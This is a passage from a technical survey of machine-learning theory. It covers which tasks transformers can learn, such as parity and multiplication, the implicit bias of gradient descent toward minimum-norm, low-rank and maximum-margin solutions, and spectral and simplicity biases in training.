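| TC0 | shallow circuits that also have majority gates can solve it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | a program can solve it that shares information between positions only by counting | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | many small machines can solve it in a fixed number of message rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
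| BAPO | little information has to pass from the earlier to the later part of the input | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Baseline: always "hard" | never | 11 | 10 | 15 |

No theory matches all the results, and "hard" predictions were right much more often than "easy" ones. In the experiment with training and test inputs of the same size, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions across the seven theories were right, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones were. This is expected of theories of expressivity, because an "easy" prediction means at best that suitable weights exist, and for TC0 only that the theory does not rule the task out.

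Most tasks turned out to be hard, so always answering "hard" would have beaten TC0 and MPC in the first experiment and every theory in the third. Altabaa and colleagues also picked many of the tasks because the theories make different predictions about them, so the counts don't estimate how accurate the theories would be on tasks in general.

Star-free, AC0 and BAPO wrongly classify majority as hard because they treat attention as picking out a few positions. Real attention can average over all of them, and the small transformers learned majority and applied it to inputs eight times longer than those in training. C-RASP can count but cannot look things up by content, so it wrongly classifies even a single content-based lookup as hard. Small transformers learned that task too.

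Four theories correctly predicted that the networks would fail to learn parity, but three of them probably did so for the wrong reason. With eight-bit inputs and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training examples themselves was between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five runs. If expressivity were the obstacle, one would expect the networks at least to memorise inputs this short. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, and a network of this size has ample room to store the answers. The image networks in the random-label experiment memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the barrier is optimisation and that sensitivity comes closest to the right mechanism. Hahn and Rofin obtained some transformers that computed parity on 25 bits, so the complete failure at eight bits must depend partly on the training set-up.

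Parities of a few fixed positions were learnable, as all seven theories predicted, but at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size from 64 bits upwards. The small transformers failed when the input specified which two or three positions to use.

The pretrained models reliably solved only two kinds of task at the largest size: checking whether every item or any item in a list has some property, and checking whether a given connection appears in a list. They failed on majority and index lookup, which much smaller transformers had learned from scratch. Transformers can represent and learn these functions, so the failures must have to do with what the pretrained models were trained on and how.

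### How intermediate steps help

Parity becomes easy if the learner also sees the answers to smaller problems. Let t_i be the parity of the first i bits. Then t_i equals t_(i−1) if the i-th bit is 0 and is the opposite if it is 1. A model that writes t_1, t_2, t_3 and so on therefore never has to compute the parity of more than two visible tokens at once. In the gradient argument, with 30 input bits and at most 30 written ones, the learner then has to choose among at most 1,770 pairs instead of a billion sets.

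Writing out intermediate steps also removes the need for high sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer writes out the states of any finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once), the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant, however long the input. When they trained a transformer to write the running parity, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. Written steps seem to help large models too. GPT-5, by then an older model, used reasoning to solve most of Altabaa and colleagues' task settings up to size 128, including all those for parity.

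Writing out steps gives a model both more computation when it answers and more detailed feedback in training. An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the effect of the feedback alone. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and the target was the parity of the slopes. The first part of the network looked at each image separately, and the second part combined the results. When trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but made no progress with three, even after 20,000 training steps. With an additional loss for the slope of each image, the same network learned within 2,500 steps. The additional loss did not change what the network could represent or how much computation it did per answer.

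Multiplication gives similar evidence for transformers. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer with two layers to multiply two four-digit numbers. If a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, the k-th digit of the product is

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

where s_k is the sum of all products a_i·b_j with i + j = k, and r_(k−1) is the carry from the digit before. The digit c_3, for example, needs four products plus a carry that depends on six others.

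After standard training on questions and answers, the model got less than 1% of the products completely right, and a model with 12 layers did no better. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later learned the third digit from the right. It never learned the four digits in between, even though they were the only remaining source of error and therefore of gradient.

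Bai and colleagues first trained a second model with the same two-layer architecture on examples that also included the partial products and running sums. They then gradually removed these steps from the examples until only the question and the answer remained. This model reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps when it answered. Since the two models had the same architecture, the first could also represent multiplication, but its training failed to find it. In the successful model, attention in the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, and the second layer retrieved the ones it needed.

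Bai and colleagues also found a remedy that uses no written steps. They added a loss that rewards the model when a simple linear formula can recover the running sum s_k + r_(k−1) from its internal numbers, and with this loss the model learned to multiply perfectly. The middle digits seem to be hard because of how many digits they depend on. Bai and colleagues describe the original problem as a failure to learn "long-range dependencies", which is a little misleading because the whole problem is only about 20 tokens long. Size can also help, as they mention a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that reached 95%.

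Labels for the intermediate steps are not always necessary, however. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a large fixed graph in which many separate paths lead outwards from one root. The training data included every connection between neighbouring points and the full paths from the root to some of the endpoints. The models had to produce the paths to the remaining endpoints. The first step after the root is hard because a model that had stored the connections as a lookup table would have to trace the whole path backwards before writing anything. Without feedback on the separate lookups, the time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the path.

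The models still succeeded, even on very large graphs. While memorising the connections, they had learned to represent each point by numbers that reflect its place in the whole graph, so points on the same path had similar representations. Finding the right first step then took one comparison instead of a long chain of lookups. Parity has no such shortcut, because the answer is uncorrelated with every smaller set of bits and the data contain no clue to a useful representation. The number of steps in the obvious solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a function is to learn. When earlier researchers put a new graph of the same shape into each prompt, so that the models could not memorise it, training failed even on small graphs.

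## Which solution does gradient descent choose where the answer can be proved?

In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the set of weights closest to its starting point among all those that fit the training data perfectly. If it starts from zero, it finds the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose a predictor outputs ax₁ + bx₂ and has one training example, with inputs (3, 4) and target 10. It fits the example perfectly when 3a + 4b = 10, which (2, 1), (−2, 4) and infinitely many other pairs (a, b) satisfy. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is (3a + 4b − 10)·(3, 4). Every step is a multiple of (3, 4), so gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move the weights along the line through (0, 0) and (3, 4). That line contains exactly one perfect fit, (1.2, 1.6), whose norm is 2.

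*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) gives a short general proof that works the same way. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weight vector w is a combination of those inputs. Any other perfect fit w + v gives the same outputs on the training data, so v has dot product zero with every training input and is therefore perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, |w + v|² = |w|² + |v|², which is larger than |w|² unless v is zero. In the example, v is a multiple of (4, −3), and the squared norm of the fit (1.2, 1.6) + t(4, −3) is 4 + 25t².

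The proof assumes that a perfect fit exists and that the steps are small enough to reach one. It also covers SGD, because each SGD step is also a combination of training inputs. Other step rules can reach a different solution. In the example, a rule that changes only the weight with the larger gradient always changes b, so it ends at (0, 2.5).

### The same functions with different weights

We can instead write each coefficient as a difference of squares, a = p² − q² and b = r² − s², and train p, q, r and s. The model can still represent exactly the functions of the form ax₁ + bx₂. All four weights start at the same small number α, so a and b both start at zero as before. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives exactly where training ends for every α under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

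Let e = 10 − 3a − 4b be the remaining error. Under gradient flow, p grows at the rate 6e·p and r at the rate 8e·r, while q and s shrink at the corresponding rates. Each weight changes in proportion to its own size, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. The result is

a = 2α²·sinh(3ν),  b = 2α²·sinh(4ν)

where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2, with e here the base of natural logarithms, and ν is a single number that rises until 3a + 4b = 10. For small ν, sinh is almost a straight line, so a and b keep the ratio 3 to 4. For large ν it is almost exponential, and b leaves a far behind.

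| Starting size α | a | b | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 2.09 | 2.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 2.36 | 2.55 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

As α shrinks, the solution found by training approaches (0, 2.5), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. On the new input (1, 0), this solution outputs 0, while the minimum-norm solution outputs 1.2. Both cases have the same data, loss, set of representable functions and starting function, so the difference comes entirely from how the weights encode the function and how large they are at the start.

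Woodworth and colleagues prove that, whenever gradient flow reaches a perfect fit in this model, it reaches the one that minimises

α²·[q(a/α²) + q(b/α²)],  with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

and one such term for every further coefficient. Near zero, q(z) behaves like z²/4, so a large α amounts to a penalty on squared coefficients. Far from zero it grows like |z|·log|z|, which for tiny α amounts to a penalty on absolute values.

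The initial weights may have to be extremely small for the absolute-value penalty to dominate. In the example, a is roughly √α·b^(3/4) when α is small, so reducing a by a factor of 10 requires reducing α by a factor of 100. If the training input is (3.9, 4) instead of (3, 4), the two coefficients grow at nearly equal rates, and reducing a to 0.1 requires an α of about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why experiments rarely show the limiting behaviour cleanly.

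Which penalty generalises better depends on the data. If only r of the d inputs matter, minimising the sum of absolute values takes a number of examples proportional to r·log d, while minimising the Euclidean norm takes a number proportional to d. With 5 relevant inputs out of 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is 46 examples compared with 10,000. But if the true coefficients in the small example are (1.2, 1.6), starting from tiny weights gives the worse answer.

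### Low rank in matrix factorisation

The preference for few nonzero coefficients has a counterpart for matrices. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix W. One can write W as a product W₂W₁ and run gradient descent on the entries of both factors, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network. If the factors are large enough, the product can be any matrix, so the known entries don't constrain the missing ones.

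The relevant measure of simplicity is rank, the number of linearly independent rows. Rank is also the number of nonzero singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent started near zero recovered symmetric 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 well from 300 linear measurements, although a symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries. They conjectured that it finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and proved this for measurement matrices that commute. For diagonal matrices, the nuclear norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so minimizing it gives the limit (0, 2.5) again.

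The conjecture turned out to be false in general. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) pointed out that when many entries are observed, the solution with the lowest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so the two can be distinguished only when few entries are observed. In those cases, gradient descent seemed to favour low rank.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) explains how low rank arises. Suppose the whole target matrix is visible, its eigenvalues are μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and the product matrix starts at α times the identity. Each eigenvalue of the product then follows an S-shaped curve, jumping from near zero to μᵢ at a time of about log(1/α)/(2μᵢ). With α = 10⁻⁶, an eigenvalue of 4 appears at time 1.7 and an eigenvalue of 1 at time 6.9. Between those times the product is close to rank 1.

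When entries are missing, training can stop at the first rank that fits. Li and colleagues show, under some technical assumptions, that gradient flow from an infinitely small start follows a greedy procedure. It fits the data as well as it can with rank 1, adds one to the rank if that fails, and repeats. Their counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose only known entries are 1, 100 and 100, plus their mirror images. The greedy procedure fits these entries with a rank-1 matrix of nuclear norm 20,002, although a rank-2 matrix fits them with a nuclear norm of 400.

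One might hope that some other norm predicts the choice. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, rule this out with a 2 × 2 matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | missing | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the missing entry is x, the determinant is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 whatever x is, so every completion has rank 2. But the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as x grows, because the two singular values always multiply to 1 and the smaller one shrinks towards 0. Both are 1 at x = 0, and they are about 100 and 0.01 at x = 100. Every norm grows without limit as x does, so minimising any norm would keep x bounded.

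Razin and Cohen prove that the determinant of the product matrix cannot change sign during training. Suppose it starts positive. As the loss falls, the two known 1s approach 1 and the lower-right entry approaches 0, so the determinant can stay positive only if x multiplied by that entry exceeds about 1. x must therefore grow without limit, at least as fast as one over the square root of the loss. This happens for half of all random starts under common distributions, however small the starting weights.

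The theorem assumes gradient flow and matching sizes in neighbouring layers, and it doesn't cover the other half of the starts. But its conclusion doesn't depend on the answer being infinite. If the known 0 is 0.01 instead, a perfect fit with a positive determinant requires x to be at least about 100, although much smaller values fit just as well. Low rank therefore describes the choice better than any norm does, at least for linear networks of this kind.

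### Lazy and rich training

In the difference-of-squares model with α = 10, training moves p from 10 to about 10.03 and r from 10 to about 10.04. With α = 0.01, r grows from 0.01 to about 1.54, more than 150 times its starting size. Researchers call training "lazy" when the weights barely move and "rich" when they reorganise.

If the weights barely move, the output is almost a linear function of them:

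f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The vector θ₀ holds the starting weights, and ∇f(x; θ₀) is the vector of rates at which the output on x changes with each weight at the start. These rates act as fixed features of the input, and training is linear regression on them. The minimum-norm theorem therefore applies, so a lazily trained network reaches the perfect fit with the smallest total movement of the weights.

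All that matters about the features is their product for each pair of inputs,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. For a neural network, K is the neural tangent kernel, and lazy training is also known as the kernel regime. In the difference-of-squares model, K is 8α² times the ordinary product x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, so a very large α leads back to (1.2, 1.6). In rich training, also called feature learning, the gradients change along the way, so the features adapt to the data.

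Early work obtained the kernel regime by making networks infinitely wide. Woodworth and colleagues build on a finding by Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors that a large enough starting scale produces it at any width. In Woodworth's models, deeper networks enter the rich regime at larger starting scales. Woodworth and colleagues argue that the rich regime is the one that matters for explaining deep learning, because a network in the kernel regime can do no more than a kernel method whose features were fixed before seeing the data. The argument is persuasive about what depth can add, but which regime a particular large network is in has to be determined by experiment.

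### Smooth curves, sharp corners and single units

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one input, the kernel regime leads to a familiar kind of curve. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved that a network with n such units ends within about 1/√n of the function that fits the data and minimises

∫ ρ(x)·(g″(x) − f₀″(x))² dx

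Here f₀ is the function the network computes before training, and the second derivative g″ measures how sharply g bends. The curvature penalty ρ depends only on the distribution of the starting weights. If f₀ is zero everywhere and the starting weights come from a suitable uniform distribution, ρ is constant and the solution is the natural cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through given points.

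For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the spline is the line y = x. For (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), it is 1.5x − 0.5x³ up to x = 1 and the mirror image after that. Its height at x = 0.5 is 0.6875, compared with 0.5 for a straight line between the points. With Gaussian starting weights of variance 1, ρ grows in proportion to (1 + x²)². The penalty for the same amount of bending is then 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the network does more of its bending near zero. Drawing the initial weights from a different distribution can therefore change the function that training finds.

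The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent with small steps, and Jin and Montúfar extend it to SGD. The theorem requires subtracting a suitable straight line from the data first, unless the network has a direct connection from input to output. It describes the function only between the smallest and largest training inputs. Within that range, adding units brings the function closer to the spline rather than making it more irregular. The set of functions training can reach has a dimension of about the number of examples, however many weights the network has.

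Outside the kernel regime, training a ReLU network can favour functions with sharp corners. Woodworth and colleagues mention that in an infinitely wide network with one input, extremely weak weight decay favours the smallest value of ∫|f″(x)| dx, the total change of slope. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), this total is 2 for two straight segments and 3 for the spline. Integrating f″(x)² instead reverses the order, because the spline's total is 6 and the corner's is infinite. As with the two solutions of 3a + 4b = 10, a squared penalty spreads the bending out, while an absolute penalty concentrates it in a few places.

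Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, found a similar concentration with several inputs. They study SGD with weight decay and added Gaussian noise in networks with one hidden layer, as the width goes to infinity and the noise then goes to zero. In this limit, the function consists of flat pieces, and the infinitely many hidden units line up in at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat cut can divide the training inputs into two groups. In one experiment, 1,000 units with two inputs each collapsed onto a few directions.

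The bound does not depend on the width or on the strength of the weight decay, but it can be very large. When each example has at least as many input numbers as there are examples, a flat cut can generally divide the examples in every possible way, so with 50 examples P is on the order of 10¹⁵. The effect is not purely implicit bias, because weight decay is an explicit penalty.

With squared loss, even a single ReLU unit can break the minimum-norm rule. Suppose an example has a negative target. Gradient descent moves the weights until the unit is off for that example, after which the example no longer affects training. Later steps for other examples may push the unit further into the off state, making the early movement unnecessary, but nothing reverses it. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir proved in 2021 that, because of such effects, no general rule of this kind predicts the outcome for every dataset.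 They also showed that the distance travelled from the start is at most twice the minimum.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, show that gradient descent does much better on typical high-dimensional data than in this worst case. For random inputs, it ends close to the minimum-norm solution but not exactly at it. The distance is of order √(n/S), where n is the number of examples and S is the sum of the variances of the inputs. With 100 examples and a million independent inputs of variance 1, the distance is about 0.01 times a constant.

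The result covers one or two units with fixed output signs, trained with small but finite steps. It also requires the number of effective input dimensions to exceed a large constant times n². Random inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so fitting one example barely affects the fit to the others. The theorem does not cover examples that interact strongly, as similar sentences in a text corpus do.

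### Maximum margin in classification

In classification, gradient descent keeps changing the weights even after every training example is classified correctly. Suppose that every label y is +1 or −1 and that some linear predictor w·x gets every sign right, so the data are linearly separable. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·w·x)) is positive for every finite w and falls towards zero as a correct w is scaled up. Gradient descent therefore increases the weights forever, and only their direction can converge.

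Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary between the classes that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, this is the direction of the shortest vector ŵ with y·ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every example. Zhao describes this as the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm result. Unlike in regression, where the starting point permanently affects the answer, the weights here converge to the same direction from every starting point.

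Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction because the loss falls off exponentially. Each example's contribution to the gradient scales roughly with exp(−y·w·x), so as the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins. Suppose there are two examples with label +1, one at (3, 4) and one at (10, 0). The shortest weight vector that gives both a score of at least 1 is (0.12, 0.16), which scores (3, 4) at exactly 1 and (10, 0) at 1.2. The weights therefore converge to the direction of (3, 4), and the easier example has no influence on that direction.

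The easier example does influence the early steps. The first step from zero weights points along (13, 4), 17 degrees above the horizontal axis, while the limit is at 53 degrees. For large t, the weights after t steps are ŵ·log t plus a correction that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The easier example's pull on the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/t^1.2, compared with 1/t for the harder one.

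The direction approaches its limit slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. If reaching some error takes a thousand steps, reaching half of it takes about a million, and a quarter of it about 10¹². Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to keep training long after the model classifies every training example correctly.

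A predictor can generalise well without coming close to the limit. Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that gradient descent achieves a good margin on most of the examples much sooner, which is enough for a guarantee about the predictor's performance on new data.

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues assumes separable data, a loss with an exponential tail and a small enough fixed step size. Losses that fall off more slowly can lead to a different direction, and so can adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

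### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this result to a class of deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without offsets are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers, because each layer contributes one factor of c. To compare margins between networks whose weights differ in size, Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin in the training set by the size of the weights raised to the power L.

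Once the training loss has fallen below a certain threshold, a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin provably never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches solutions to the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes gradient flow.

Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST's handwritten digits. With a constant step size, the normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data, but had reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round to zero.

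A point can satisfy the first-order conditions without solving the problem, just as a function can have zero slope at a point that isn't a minimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that the limit need not even be a local optimum. Its example has two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1, and a network with two hidden ReLU units. At the start, one unit is on for both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the other is off for both. The unit that is off receives no gradient and never changes, so training can only use the active unit to fit both inputs.

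In the limit, the active unit has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, up to a common scale factor. When the network is scaled so that both inputs have a margin of exactly 1, its squared weights sum to 8. If each unit handled one input instead, the sum would be about 3.9. Small changes to the limiting network also reduce the sum while keeping both margins at 1 or more. Vardi and colleagues show that, for inputs pointing in almost opposite directions, the limiting network's sum can exceed the smallest possible sum by any factor.

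Vardi and colleagues stress that such a start has a fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation. In this example, about 0.6% of starts meet the conditions if the starting directions are uniformly random, and a wider network is more likely to have a unit that is on for just one of the inputs. The failure can also occur when no unit is completely off. With four hidden units, they construct a case in which every unit has nonzero weights and the limit is still not a local optimum.

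They also prove that fully connected networks without a nonlinear activation reach the global optimum at any depth. ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, in the limiting network, no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. Training is therefore guaranteed to maximise the margin only for some architectures, though it tends to do so for others.

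### How far language models are from the assumptions

Language models violate most of the conditions in these theorems, often by a wide margin.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| The training loss can fall to zero | minimum norm, maximum margin, matrix factorisation | The same words continue in different ways, and the weights cannot store all the text |
| Very small steps, or gradient flow | nearly all the results | Finite steps on random batches, usually with Adam or a newer optimiser such as Muon |
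| The network is homogeneous | Lyu and Li, Vardi and colleagues | Layer normalisation and connections that skip layers break the scaling rule |
| One hidden layer, infinitely or extremely wide | Jin and Montúfar, Liang and colleagues | Many layers of finite width |
| Far more input dimensions than examples | Lai and colleagues | Trillions of tokens, each represented by thousands of numbers |
| Unlimited training time | maximum margin | A fixed budget of steps |

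The first assumption fails most clearly. For cross-entropy, Lyu and Li's theorem requires the loss summed over all training examples to fall below log 2, or about 0.69. With a trillion training tokens, the average loss per token would have to fall below 7 × 10⁻¹³, which means predicting practically every token with certainty. Language models come nowhere near this, so the theorem never applies to their training.

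The solution can depend on how long training runs, even when the architecture and data meet all of a theorem's conditions. Vardi describes results for linear networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. If training continues forever, these networks converge to a sparse predictor, whatever the scale of their starting weights. If training stops once the loss reaches 10⁻¹⁰, a large enough starting scale leads instead to the predictor that maximises the ordinary Euclidean margin. A theorem about the limit can therefore be wrong about a network that has stopped training, even if the network fits its training data almost perfectly.

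## Do trained networks prefer simple functions?

In most experiments, gradient descent fits simple patterns before complicated ones, so a network learns a simple function if training stops early or if simple patterns are enough to fit the data. But researchers use "simple" for several different properties, and a function can be simple in one sense and very complex in another.

### Measures of simplicity

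Four measures are common:

- A function has low frequency if slow waves are enough to build it, so its output changes little between nearby inputs.
- It has few linear pieces if a small number of straight segments or flat surfaces make up its graph, or the boundary it draws between classes.
- A linear function can have low rank, the kind of simplicity that appeared in matrix factorisation.
- A function has a short description if a short computer program can compute it. The length in bits of the shortest such program is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f).

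The table shows how three of them disagree.

| Function | Frequency | Linear pieces | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sawtooth built from twenty tents | very high | 1,048,576 | short |
| A sum of 2,352 inputs with random coefficients | low | 1 | long |
| x² between 0 and 1 | low | infinitely many | short |

A function can also be simple by description length but not by rank. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix can be described in a few words, since it returns its input unchanged, but it has full rank. Sensitivity, which helped explain why parity is hard, is closely related to frequency when the inputs are strings of bits.

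In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measure the complexity of a function f by its description length in bits, K(f). About 2^K functions have descriptions of K bits, so if all functions were equally likely, almost every function that fits the data would be complex. Mingard and colleagues argue that networks instead favour each function roughly in proportion to 2^(−K(f)). This factor halves with each extra bit, which cancels the doubling in the number of functions.

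A function's description length depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that changing the encoding can make a short description long and a long one short. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter, but for any number of suitably placed inputs, α can be chosen to produce any pattern of positive and negative outputs.

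### Errors that shrink at different rates

In the kernel regime, where the weights barely change during training, the kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. For example, two nearby inputs might have targets 1 and 0, with K equal to 0.505 for each input with itself and 0.495 between the two. A training step on the first input that raises its output would then raise the output on the second almost as much.

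The two errors can be split into their average and their difference. Under gradient flow, the average shrinks at the rate 0.505 + 0.495 = 1 and the difference at the rate 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. If both outputs start at 0, they are 0.52 and 0.47 at t = 5, so the network has learned the average of the targets but almost none of their difference. At t = 100, the average error is effectively zero, but exp(−1), or 37%, of the difference remains, and the outputs are 0.82 and 0.18.

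With more examples there are more such patterns of error, called eigenfunctions of the kernel, and each has its own rate λ:

error at time t = error at the start × exp(−λt)

Patterns that vary slowly across the inputs usually have a large rate λ, and patterns that alternate between neighbours have a small one. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The rates also tend to be very unequal, with a few large ones and a long tail of small ones. Montúfar (2024), in *Spectral biases*, shows this for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

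Montúfar also gives conditions under which a finite network follows these rates early in training, on both the training data and new inputs. The required width grows only in proportion to the number of examples, but it grows with the fourth power of the training time, so the guarantee for a network of fixed width covers only a short period of training. The theorem requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU.

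### One component at a time

Deep linear networks started near zero learn in a different way. Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved their training exactly and found long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss. In the simplest case, with two layers that start out balanced and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the strength u of each component follows

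du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where s is the component's strength in the data, a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. This gives the same S-shaped growth as in matrix factorisation. From a start at u₀, the component reaches half its final value after a time of about log(s/u₀)/(2s), which is proportional to 1/s apart from the logarithm.

Suppose u₀ is one millionth and two components have strengths 1 and 0.1. At t = 10 the stronger one has reached 99.8% of its full strength and the weaker one 0.007%, so the rank of the learned function rises in steps here too. In the kernel regime, with rates of 1 and 0.1, the weaker one would already have reached 63%.

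This order puts the strongest component first, and that component need not be the simplest. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position indicated the label. Locating a pixel is simpler than recognising a digit by almost any measure. Yet the network relied mainly on the digit for much of training with SGD, though not with the newer optimiser Muon. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage. They suggest that the digit was the stronger feature before this change, and that brightening the pixel reversed the order.

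### Slow waves before fast ones

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on frequency in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They added up ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, and sampled the sum at 200 points. They then trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units for 80,000 steps, using all 200 points at every step. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest.

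The kernel formula predicts that the starting size of an error component has no effect on how fast it shrinks. In a deep linear network, however, a component's strength determines when the network learns it. So no single order of learning holds for all networks, and "simple first" describes at least two different effects.

Rahaman and colleagues also added noise to the targets in a task with two classes of MNIST digits. With high-frequency noise, the error on held-out images fell early in training, as the network learned the digits, and rose later as it fitted the noise. Low-frequency noise did more harm because the network fitted it from the start. The preference for low frequencies therefore protects against noise only if the noise has a higher frequency than the signal and training stops before the network fits it.

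Frequency also depends on how the data lie in the input space. In another experiment, the inputs lay on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the target was a wave along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned high-frequency waves, because a wave with a high frequency along a winding curve can have a low frequency across the plane. Two networks fitted a wave of 200 cycles on a flower with 20 petals almost perfectly, but their outputs differed widely away from the curve.

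### Simple statistics before complex ones

Researchers have also studied which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. For a class of images, the first-order statistics are each pixel's average value, the second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) made a series of artificial copies of CIFAR-10, each preserving more of these statistics than the last. They trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, on the real photographs and on each copy, starting from the same weights each time, and always tested it on real photographs. As long as the network trained on a copy is as accurate as the one trained on real photographs, the structure missing from that copy makes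 no difference to what the network can do.

| Training images | What they preserve | Steps with the same accuracy as real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one Gaussian per class | averages and pairwise statistics only | about 50 |
| Output of ten generative networks, one per class | some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
| Output of a diffusion model | higher-order statistics, more accurately | about 2,000 |

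The same order appeared in a vision transformer and in a network already trained on ImageNet. But a network can learn more complex statistics without learning a more complex function. Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single unit whose boundary between two classes is always a straight line. During training, the line turned first to the best position given the class averages, then to the best position given both the averages and the pairwise statistics, and finally towards the true boundary.

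Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, extended the idea to language models. In text, these statistics correspond to n-gram frequencies, meaning how often each token, pair of tokens or longer sequence occurs. The researchers generated one set of artificial texts by drawing each token independently according to its overall frequency, and another by letting each token depend only on the one before. They then measured the Pythia models' loss on these texts at many points in training. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion weights.

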